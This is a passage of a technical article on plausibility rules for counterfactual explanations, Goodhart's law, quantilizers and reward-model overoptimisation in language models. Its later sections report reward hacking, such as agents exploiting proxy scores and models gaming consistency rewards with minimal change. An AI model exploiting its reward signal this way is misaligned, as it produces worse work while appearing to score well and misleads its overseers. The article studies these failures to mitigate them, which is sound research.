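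Without the GROUP statement, the closest approved profile would be the applicant with an income of 105,000. With it, the search can't return that profile because nobody in the database has that income with education level 3. Such people could exist, so the rule excludes what may be the most useful answer.

### How often generated profiles break rules

Many programs for counterfactual explanations have no rules that link features. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), one of the best known, looks for several profiles that change the decision, stay close to the original and differ from each other. Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa (2026) point out in *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* that DiCE lets users limit each feature's range but doesn't handle relationships between features.

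In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints*, Asael, Deutch and colleagues (2026) measured how often DiCE's profiles break such relationships. A denial constraint forbids a combination of conditions. Some constraints apply to a single record, such as the rule that nobody under 17 has a doctorate. Others compare two records, such as the rule that if two homes are of the same type, the one with more bedrooms and more bathrooms cannot have less floor space. A new profile breaks a two-record rule if it conflicts with even one record in the database.

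A program found most of the rules by searching each dataset for patterns, and the team added some single-record rules by hand for Adult and NY. They trained a neural network on each dataset, chose ten records from each, and used DiCE to generate five changed profiles per record. They averaged the results over ten runs.

| Dataset | Records | What the model predicts | Rules | DiCE profiles that broke at least one rule |
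|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 30,014 | income above $50,000 | 6 | 100% |
| Tax (artificial records) | 99,904 | tax rate above 5% | 8 | 100% |
| NY (homes for sale) | 2,996 | price above $1 million | 9 | 97.1% |
| Census | 94,786 | income | 200 | 55.9% |

These percentages depend on how strict the rules are. In the paper's worked example, a Manhattan flat with one bedroom, one bathroom and 1,750 square feet counts as unrealistic because the database contains a flat with two bedrooms, two bathrooms and only 1,400 square feet. But a large one-bedroom flat could exist. One of the replacements the paper accepts has one bedroom, three bathrooms and 1,568 square feet, which seems stranger. Another rule in the example limits Manhattan homes to four bedrooms, although some have more.

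If the rules in the test resemble these, the 97.1 per cent for NY mostly reflects conflicts with patterns in fewer than 3,000 listings and is weak evidence of how many of the homes are impossible. A few odd records are less likely to explain the result for Adult, because the average DiCE profile in that dataset conflicted with about 779 records.

Asael and colleagues also tested four methods that try to keep profiles realistic, including two that use a generative model of the data. They tried each method on ten people from Adult. Every profile with properly formed values broke at least one rule, and the methods averaged 3.5 to 4.1 broken rules, hardly fewer than DiCE's 4.2. This comparison used only Adult, where DiCE also failed every time, so the methods might do better than DiCE on other data.

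### What it costs to enforce the rules

Asael and colleagues take each of DiCE's profiles and use a logic solver to find the closest one that obeys the rules. They then run the model on the repaired profile, because the repair may have reversed the decision. In the worked example, the repair shrank the 1,750-square-foot flat to 704 square feet, and the model no longer valued it at over $1 million. The search then continued from the smaller flat. The final profiles never break a stated rule, because the solver only returns profiles that obey them all.

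These profiles were less than 10 per cent farther from the original records than DiCE's on Adult and Tax, up to about 31 per cent farther on Census, and 36 to 45 per cent closer on NY. Extra rules can't bring the closest possible profile any closer, so DiCE's profiles for NY must have been much farther away than necessary. The figures therefore compare two imperfect searches and do not isolate the distance added by the rules. The new method took between 2.9 and 10.5 times as long as DiCE on three of the datasets.

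A more serious drawback is that some people receive no answer. Asemota and Hooker compared an ordinary genetic algorithm with one that favours changes similar to those real people have gone through over time. The Adult dataset has no records over time, so they simulated people changing jobs, gaining qualifications and growing older. When the target was a predicted income above $50,000, the average share of successful profiles fell from 93 per cent with the ordinary algorithm to 53 per cent with the new one. The share of people with no successful profile rose from 2 to 22 per cent.

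In return, the share of profiles that changed a feature that was supposed to stay fixed fell from 84 per cent to zero. These features included nationality and marital status, which the simulation kept constant even though people marry. With a target of $30,000, which more people reach, only 3 per cent were left without a successful profile.

When a search with plausibility rules finds no answer, that result can be informative. If a model relies heavily on race or sex, directly or through other features, some applicants may have no realistic way to change its decision. Asemota and Hooker warn that this could affect a whole class of people. A search without rules would hide the problem by suggesting changes they cannot make.

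### Random search under the same rules

In *PACE*, Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues (2026) tested whether the benefit comes from the rules or from the way a program searches. Their method, also called PACE, uses logic programming to list the profiles that the rules allow, starting with single changes, and gets the model's prediction for each one. They tested it on 1,000 people from the Adult dataset, using five features. Age and sex were fixed, education could move only to a neighbouring level, occupation could change only between listed pairs of jobs, and weekly hours could change by 5 or 10.

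| Method | People with a profile that changes the decision | Profiles that obey the rules |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | 24.0% | 100% |
| Gradient search (Wachter-style) | 13.1% | 0.8% |
| Generative model (VCNet-style) | 32.5% | 45.2% |
| Generative model (C-CHVAE-style) | 53.1% | 17.1% |
| DiCE | 74.2% | 4.2% |
| Random search | 77.8% | 2.7% |

PACE scores 100 per cent because it considers only profiles that obey the rules. Iakovets and colleagues therefore ran a second test on 200 people, in which random search also drew only from the allowed profiles. Both methods found a successful profile for 29.5 per cent of the people, with the same average number of changes, and random search took slightly less time. A random search that ignored the rules and discarded forbidden profiles afterwards succeeded for 22 per cent, because only 10.8 per cent of its proposals were allowed.

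The gain in plausibility therefore came from the rules, not from PACE's way of searching. This is unsurprising because the rules allowed an average of only about 57 profiles in a related test, and random search, with 500 tries per person, would almost certainly have drawn all of them.

When the team loosened the rules to allow an average of 703 profiles, a complete search succeeded for 76.7 per cent of people, compared with 66.7 per cent for a random search with 80 tries. But the complete search tested nearly nine times as many profiles. A more efficient search, such as a genetic algorithm, becomes useful when there are too many allowed profiles to test them all.

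The study used one dataset and hand-written rules, and the gradient and generative methods were simplified versions of the originals. The rules also allow some strange changes. Education can go down, for example from a master's degree to a bachelor's. A person can also gain a degree without getting older, which GeCo's example rules forbid. PACE counts both changes as fully plausible.

Iakovets and colleagues also checked the profiles with a measure that did not depend on the rules. PACE's profiles had an average distance of 0.354 from their five nearest neighbours in the training data, compared with 0.944 for an unconstrained search. This supports the claim that the rules keep profiles realistic, but the rules allow only small steps, which would keep almost any profile close to the real person it started from.

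### Where the rules come from

People who know the subject can write rules that need no data, such as the rule that age only increases. Anyone can read these rules and object to them. But Asemota and Hooker point out that users may not know enough about the task, may face too many features, and may build their own prejudices into the rules.

They illustrate the difficulty using hospital records with 1,350 features. When DiCE could change any feature, fewer than a third of the patients received even one profile that met the study's standard of plausibility, which was based on changes seen in other patients. When it could change only vital signs, such as heart rate, every profile it found met the standard, but this restriction left it able to find profiles for only 120 of the 229 patients.

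A program can also derive rules from combinations in the data, as GeCo does with its groups. This can reveal relationships that no expert thought to mention, but a pattern that holds throughout one dataset may have many exceptions elsewhere. It can also produce too many rules to review. The program that Asael and colleagues used found 2,566 rules for Census, and the team kept a random 200 to make the calculations manageable.

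The strictest version of this approach offers the applicant only complete profiles of real people from the database. When some features had to stay fixed, Asael and colleagues found no suitable person in 10 to 20 per cent of cases. On three of the four datasets, the people they did find were 63 to 197 per cent farther from the applicant than the solver's profiles were. Showing an applicant a real person's profile may also reveal another customer's data.

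The third source is an estimate of how common similar profiles are. Oliveira and colleagues use an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data into smaller parts. Unusual profiles end up alone after a few splits, and the search rejects them as outliers. This method requires no written rules and can use many features together. But the user has to decide how rare a profile must be to be rejected, and as with surrogate models, an impossible combination can still pass.

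Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *CEL*, compared 14 methods on 18 datasets, using estimated density to measure plausibility. No method was best in every respect. CCHVAE, one of the two generative methods that Asael and colleagues tested, did well on density, while DiCE's results were moderate. Yet every CCHVAE profile in the Adult test broke at least one denial constraint. Good density results therefore don't remove the need to check profiles against the rules, at least if the rules are sound.

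Users can combine sources of plausibility rules. Bobek and colleagues let experts specify relationships or a program learn them from data, and the search penalises profiles that violate them. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) combines expert rules, including one that more education means a higher age, with relationships inferred from the data and an estimate of density.

### Real people whom the rules exclude

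The main objection to plausibility rules is that they can exclude people who exist but are rare. Researchers who generate artificial populations for transport models face the same problem, because they can't tell from a sample alone whether a missing combination is impossible (a structural zero) or exists but wasn't sampled (a sampling zero).

Suppose that each person in a city has a 1 per cent chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample contains nobody with a certain combination depends on how many people have it:

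| People in the city with the combination | Chance that the sample has none |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |

A rule that rejects unseen combinations always rejects the impossible one in the first row, but nine times out of ten it also rejects a combination that ten real people have.

A rule that rejects combinations missing from a sample is more likely to reject realistic profiles of minorities. Suppose a sample of 1,000 people includes 980 from an ethnic majority and 20 from a minority, and 1 per cent of each group have a certain combination of job and income. The chance that the sample contains nobody with that combination is about 82 per cent for the minority and 0.005 per cent for the majority. If the rule treats ethnicity as part of the combination, it will probably reject this job and income for minority applicants but is very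 unlikely to do so for majority applicants.

Asemota and Hooker warn that density may similarly be higher around the majority, leading to worse explanations for minorities. A user can avoid the problem in this example by leaving ethnicity out of the combination, so that all 1,000 people count as evidence for everyone.

*Feasible and Novel Synthetic Population Generation with Tabular and Sequential Travel Attributes* (Abbasi, Patterson and Farooq, 2026) treated the 162,588 people in a Montreal travel survey as a complete population. A 1 per cent sample contained only 14.7 per cent of the population's combinations of seven attributes. Those combinations covered 78.2 per cent of the people, so a rule that accepted only sampled combinations would reject the other 21.8 per cent.

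The Korean study described earlier, *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models*, measured both errors. Each model learned from a 5 per cent sample and then generated as many artificial people as the full survey contained, just over a million. The study took the results for two older types of model, called WGAN and VAE, from previous work. The table includes one version of each:

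| Method | Artificial people whose combination exists in the survey | Real people whose combination the method produces |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse of sampled combinations only | 100% | 56.4% |
| WGAN | 89.2% | 74.1% |
| VAE | 74.1% | 82.3% |
| Diffusion model | 81.1% | 83.8% |

The diffusion model covers far more real people than the sampled combinations do, but about 200,000 of its artificial people have a combination that nobody in the survey has.

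Some of those combinations probably exist, because the survey covers only part of the country. *A Deep Generative Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis* (2022) criticises earlier research for counting a combination as a structural zero if it was absent from a survey of about 75,000 people. A survey of a million people reduces but does not remove this bias. The Montreal survey covers about 4 per cent of the region's population, so a combination that ten residents share has about a 66 per cent chance of being absent from it. These studies therefore tend to overstate how many generated people are impossible.

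Both errors can sometimes be reduced at once. Abbasi and colleagues rewarded their model during training for producing more varied people. The share of artificial people with a combination found in the survey rose by 2.1 to 3.7 percentage points, and the share of missing combinations that the model recovered rose by 6.6 to 10.0 points. They avoided strict rules because these could also block rare but valid combinations.

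Even researchers who draw the distinction can misjudge a case. Abbasi and colleagues list a young person in full retirement among the logically impossible combinations, but someone could retire at 30 after selling a company. Asael and colleagues argue that overly specific rules only narrow the choice of profiles and never let an invalid one through. That would hold only if the rule set included every true rule, which is doubtful for Census, where the team used 200 of the 2,566 rules. The team also treats excluding real people as harmless, although an applicant may lose the only advice she could have followed.

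A safer approach is to forbid only what logic, physics or the order of events rules out, and to treat rarity as a matter of degree. GeCo's mutation already treats rarity this way for single features, choosing common values more often without excluding rare ones. For combinations, the user could replace a GROUP statement with a small penalty on unseen pairs. In the worked example, the woman could then learn that an income of 105,000 would be enough, with a note that nobody in the lender's records has that income at her level of education.

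## Proxy objectives and outputs that no real population produces

People seldom optimise exactly what they want. A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the real goal, and most fitness functions are proxies. Suppose a firm uses the fitness function from the worked example, f = 2S + W − 0.5A, as a proxy for skill. The search then goes wrong in four steps:

1. The firm can't measure skill directly. It looks at its past staff and finds that those with a higher f were usually more skilled.
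2. Everyone in its records exists. The records therefore support the link between f and skill only for combinations of age, schooling and work that real people have.
3. A search for the highest f covers every combination. No feasible profile scores above 49, but 6,200 impossible ones do, so the search ends among them.
4. Nothing in the records implies that f still tracks skill there, and a person who cannot exist has no level of skill to track.

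The argument shows that the evidence no longer supports the link, but the link may still hold. For example, a formula for the weight of steel bars that was tested only on short ones also works for long ones, because the density of steel stays the same.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in data tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. Most people know a later version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. Most of their discussion assumes someone who accepts only cases that score above a threshold on the proxy, but they note that evolutionary selection is an important related case.

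Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. The highest scores combine a good true value with favorable noise, so they overstate the true value, as do the scores of the winners a surrogate model picks. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, where the tallest candidates will usually be good choices but not as good as their height suggests.

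In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the old relationship between the proxy and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant divide this variant into two types. In "model insufficiency", one relationship holds everywhere, but the proxy captures only a simplified version of it. In a "change in regime", the relationship itself changes beyond some boundary. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than it was built to measure.

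The impossible profile is mainly a case of extremal Goodhart. The boundary here is the limit of what can exist, and beyond it the goal is undefined, whereas in the usual case the goal just takes a different value. The failure doesn't require random noise, since it also occurred with the surrogate that was exact for every possible person.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy, or something connected with it, in a way that breaks its link with the goal. Two school tests may agree because both reflect what pupils know. If a teacher trains pupils in test-taking, scores rise on both tests but reflect knowledge less accurately.

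Adversarial Goodhart involves another person with different aims. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that a reward for dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras.

### What a feasibility constraint cannot cure

A constraint that removes impossible profiles solves part of the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. It doesn't prevent regressional errors, because a search can still overrate a feasible candidate. It also doesn't help when people have made the proxy meaningless, for example by training pupils for a test, because those pupils' profiles are possible and the constraint won't remove them.

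The feasibility constraint rejects only impossible profiles, so people can still cheat by submitting false but feasible ones. The 24-year-old graduate in the worked example, who has 16 years of schooling and two of work, could claim 18 years of schooling and no work. Her false profile would satisfy the constraint, and its fitness would be 24 instead of 22.

Extremal errors can remain even among feasible candidates. Suppose the true value of W years of work is W − 0.02W², which rises until year 25 and then falls. A firm whose staff all have five years of work or less could fit the line 0.9W, which is off by at most 0.125 over that range. For someone with 50 years of work, the line predicts 45, but the true value is zero. A 70-year-old with 14 years of schooling could have worked that long, so no rule about dates would reject the profile.

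### Quantilizers

A quantilizer limits how far the search can depart from known cases without requiring a list of what to forbid. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop. The user chooses a base distribution, such as the actions people usually take, and ranks its cases by the proxy. The quantilizer then draws a case at random from the top fraction q of the distribution, in proportion to the cases' base probabilities. With q = 1 it only imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring case in that distribution.

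Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's main guarantee. Cases in the top fraction become at most 1/q times as likely as before, and all others get a probability of zero. So for every case a,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all cases gives

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a).

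The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm under the base distribution. If q = 0.01, a harm that occurs in one of 100,000 draws from the base distribution occurs in at most one of 1,000 draws from the quantilizer. This bound holds even if the user doesn't know what the harm is or how to detect it. Since 1/q times zero is zero, the quantilizer also never selects a profile whose base probability is zero, however high its score.

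The worked example shows how much fitness this costs, and how much depends on the base. The table treats all profiles in each base as equally likely:

| Base distribution | Rule | Average fitness of the result | Impossible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All feasible profiles | random draw | 9.8 | none |
| All feasible profiles | quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 42.8 | none |
| All feasible profiles | maximum | 49 | none |
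| Whole search space | quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 71.4 | all |
| Whole search space | maximum | 81 | all |

The quantilizer achieves most of the possible gain when its base distribution is sound. If the base is the whole search space, the top 1 per cent contains only impossible profiles, so the quantilizer is no safer than taking the maximum.

### Objections to quantilizers

The base may contain harmful cases. Suppose that one record in 10,000 is a typing error that describes an 18-year-old with 50 years of work. This record has the highest fitness, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks it once in 100 draws on average, and one with q = 0.0001 picks it every time. The guarantee gives no protection against a harm whose frequency in the base is q or more.

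Modelling the base can also be hard. If there are too few real cases to draw from directly, the user needs a generative model, whose errors can give impossible profiles a positive probability. The bound then applies to the model's distribution instead of the real one. A genetic algorithm that starts from real profiles can produce impossible ones too, because crossover creates candidates that the base never contained.

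Quantilizers also give up some of the best results. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a base distribution of actions that a good human might take. One draw from it is very unlikely to be a plan to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve a problem in quantum chemistry. A lower q makes both more likely. The strange but valid mathematical functions that AlphaEvolve found would almost never have been drawn from a base distribution of functions written by people.

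Repetition also weakens the guarantee. A harm with a probability of one in 1,000 per draw has a 63 per cent chance of occurring at least once in 1,000 independent draws. If the user applies the rule separately to each of ten steps in a plan, with q = 0.01, a plan can become up to 10²⁰ times as likely as under the base. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, acknowledges in its summary *New paper* (2015) that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

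According to Carey, quantilizers give the best guarantee when the proxy can overrate a case by any amount but underrate it only by a limited amount. If overrating is limited instead, either imitating the base distribution or maximizing the proxy gives a better guarantee.

His tests on three computer games had mixed results. Agents trained to maximise the proxy exploited it in every game. In Hopper, for example, the proxy was how far a one-legged robot leaned forward, and the agent leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers trained on human play did better than these agents in all three games. But plain imitation was somewhat better than the quantilizers in two games, including the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied. It was clearly worse only in Hopper, against a quantilizer with q = 0.01. The quantilizers learned from a limited number of recorded games, so they could only approximate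 the distribution that the theory assumes.

### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. The developers then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a surrogate, so it has errors that training can exploit. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

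The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Asking people to judge every stage of training would have been too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for them. The team trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimised responses for a proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

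They used two methods. Best-of-n generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. To measure how far each method had moved from the original model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x)/p₀(x)),

where p₀(x) is the original model's probability of writing response x, and p(x) is the probability after optimisation. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n, the standard formula is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

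In both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

α describes the early gain and β the later decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data led to higher gold scores. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

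Regressional Goodhart alone can't explain the decline, because with independent, normally distributed noise, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score, even if the gain is smaller than it looks. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

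The same pattern appears when developers train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

### Penalties for departing from the original model

The usual safeguard is to subtract a KL penalty, so that training maximises

average reward − β × KL.

(This β is the weight of the penalty and is unrelated to the β in the curves above.) The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without the penalty, the language model may exploit errors in the reward model.

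In theory the penalty works much like a quantilizer. The best possible distribution under it is proportional to

p₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β),

where r(x) is the reward. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) points out that if rewards are either 0 or 1, no output can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as before, and outputs with a probability of zero stay impossible. With β = 0.217 the factor is 100, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. But if rewards can reach 10, the factor becomes 10²⁰, and if they have no upper limit, neither does the factor. Language models also give almost every text some positive probability, so the exclusion of impossible outputs offers little protection here.

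In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty made training stop at a smaller divergence, but the gold score at any given divergence was no better than without a penalty. They compare the effect to stopping early and warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

Later research has identified several ways a KL penalty can fail. The penalty for a shortcut is small if the original model already takes it fairly often. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that training with a penalty weight of 0.1 improved the model briefly before it became unstable, while a weight of 1 limited both useful and harmful changes.

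A shortcut can also incur little penalty because it changes only a few words. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses training that rewards a model when its final answer agrees with most of its other attempts. The penalty for changing the model's output adds up over all the words of a response. The model can therefore earn the reward with the least penalty by settling on one final answer and leaving the long reasoning before it almost unchanged.

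In some cases the pull towards the original model fades as the model moves away. *Abstention as an Action* (2026) shows this for a model that learns when to decline to answer because wrong answers lose points. If p is the probability of answering and v = ln(p/(1 − p)) is the number that training adjusts, the strength of the pull is

p × (1 − p) × (v − v₀),

where v₀ is the original value of v. Suppose the original model answers 99 per cent of the time. When training has reduced this to 50 per cent, the pull is about 1.15. At 0.1 per cent it is only 0.0115, a hundredth as strong, although the model has moved much further.

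Another approach is to replace the reference model from time to time. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), resetting the reference this way led to better gold scores than a fixed penalty or one that weakened on a schedule. The paper suggests that each reset keeps the model near the region where the reward model was last reliable. This doesn't always work. The unstable runs in *ARMOR* also used the best model so far as their reference.

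Taken together, these results suggest that a KL penalty can limit or delay the decline but does not reliably prevent it.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

The worst case is a reward model that occasionally makes enormous errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, another model can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence from the original arbitrarily close to zero. If the extreme rewards come from errors, the new model's responses may be no better than the original's.

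Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. A model can then increase the share of responses with such errors to 10/t and leave the rest in their old proportions. The average error in those responses is 1.5t, so this adds about 15 to the average reward for any large t, but the cost varies widely:

| Size of error t | Share of responses with a larger error | Gain in average reward | KL divergence | Largest possible gain for the same KL if errors were normal |
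|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 0.024 |

The last column assumes a standard deviation of 1. For a normal distribution, the gain can't exceed √(2 × KL), so the KL penalty for exploiting errors grows at least with the square of the gain. With heavy tails, the penalty is lower for rarer and more extreme errors.

A penalty based on the chi-squared divergence can help. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a study of robots that plan with learned rewards, reports that Huang and colleagues showed such penalties give guarantees that KL penalties cannot. The chi-squared divergence averages the square of p(x)/p₀(x) over the original distribution and subtracts 1, so it penalizes large increases in probability far more heavily than KL does. In the table's two cases it is about 100,000 and 100 million. The penalty limits the gain from errors whenever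 their variance is finite, as it is here, but not when their tails are even heavier.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models and found no clear sign of them. For one model, they searched for texts with extremely high rewards. Replacing 1 per cent of responses with the highest-reward text they found would have raised the average reward by only about 0.026, at a KL divergence of more than 13. These results are reassuring about those models, but the team could search only a tiny part of all possible texts.

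### When a proxy stays reliable

Light tails are not enough to make a proxy safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty keeps improving results if errors are both light-tailed and independent of the goal. They suspect that the decline Gao and colleagues measured occurred because the errors were not independent.

One of their examples shows how this can happen. Suppose the quality of responses is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for responses whose quality is above 1 or below −1. For the ordinary responses in between, it makes normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Responses that score above 1.5 have an average quality of about 0.7, but those that score above 3 average only about 0.35. Nearly all the responses that score above 3 are ordinary ones with large errors, because responses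 whose quality is actually above 3 are even rarer.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also drop the assumption of independence. If the goal and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, then for a high threshold m on the proxy, the expected value of the goal is roughly

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

The sign of a + c also determines whether the proxy and the goal are positively correlated, so in the normal case a proxy that is useful on average stays useful however strong the selection. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" because the true value of the top candidates keeps rising even as the proxy becomes worse at ranking them.

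In the second case, the errors are heavy-tailed, and large ones tend to occur where the goal is low. Strong selection then drives the goal to its minimum. Lighter tails normally reduce the danger, but here they make the goal fall faster, so a user needs to know where the errors occur as well as how large they are.

These conditions are hard to check because they concern extreme cases, which are rare in any sample. The impossible profiles don't fit this framework, which assumes that every candidate has a true value. The comparison with language models is therefore closest for candidates that are possible but unfamiliar.

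### Restricting the search or improving the score

For impossible candidates, restricting the search is the only real remedy, because no measurement can correct their scores.

For possible candidates, both approaches can help, and the right restriction depends on the quality of the score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxy models of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their theory predicts that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

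√(the smaller of ln M and K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. If K is too small, the search wastes what the reward model has learned, and if it is too large, the search exploits the model's errors. The limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. For best-of-n, this means that a user with ten times as many comparisons can choose from about ten times as many responses.

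Under the formula, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the best achievable gain by only about a quarter. The predicted growth, in proportion to the square root of ln M, fitted the experiments closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy model, but growth in proportion to ln M fitted almost as well, at 0.990. For the larger models, the square root's advantage was clearer when the comparisons contained no noise.

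Improving the proxy score is the better choice when the fault lies within the range of normal behaviour, because a model that already apologises often can apologise more without moving far from where it started. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as a last resort that limits the damage from a bad proxy without repairing it. The paper also notes that some large training runs for reasoning now work without a KL penalty, one of which scored results with fixed rules instead of a learned reward model. A rule that checks a final answer is harder to exploit than a learned estimate of what people like, so the model can safely move further from its starting point.
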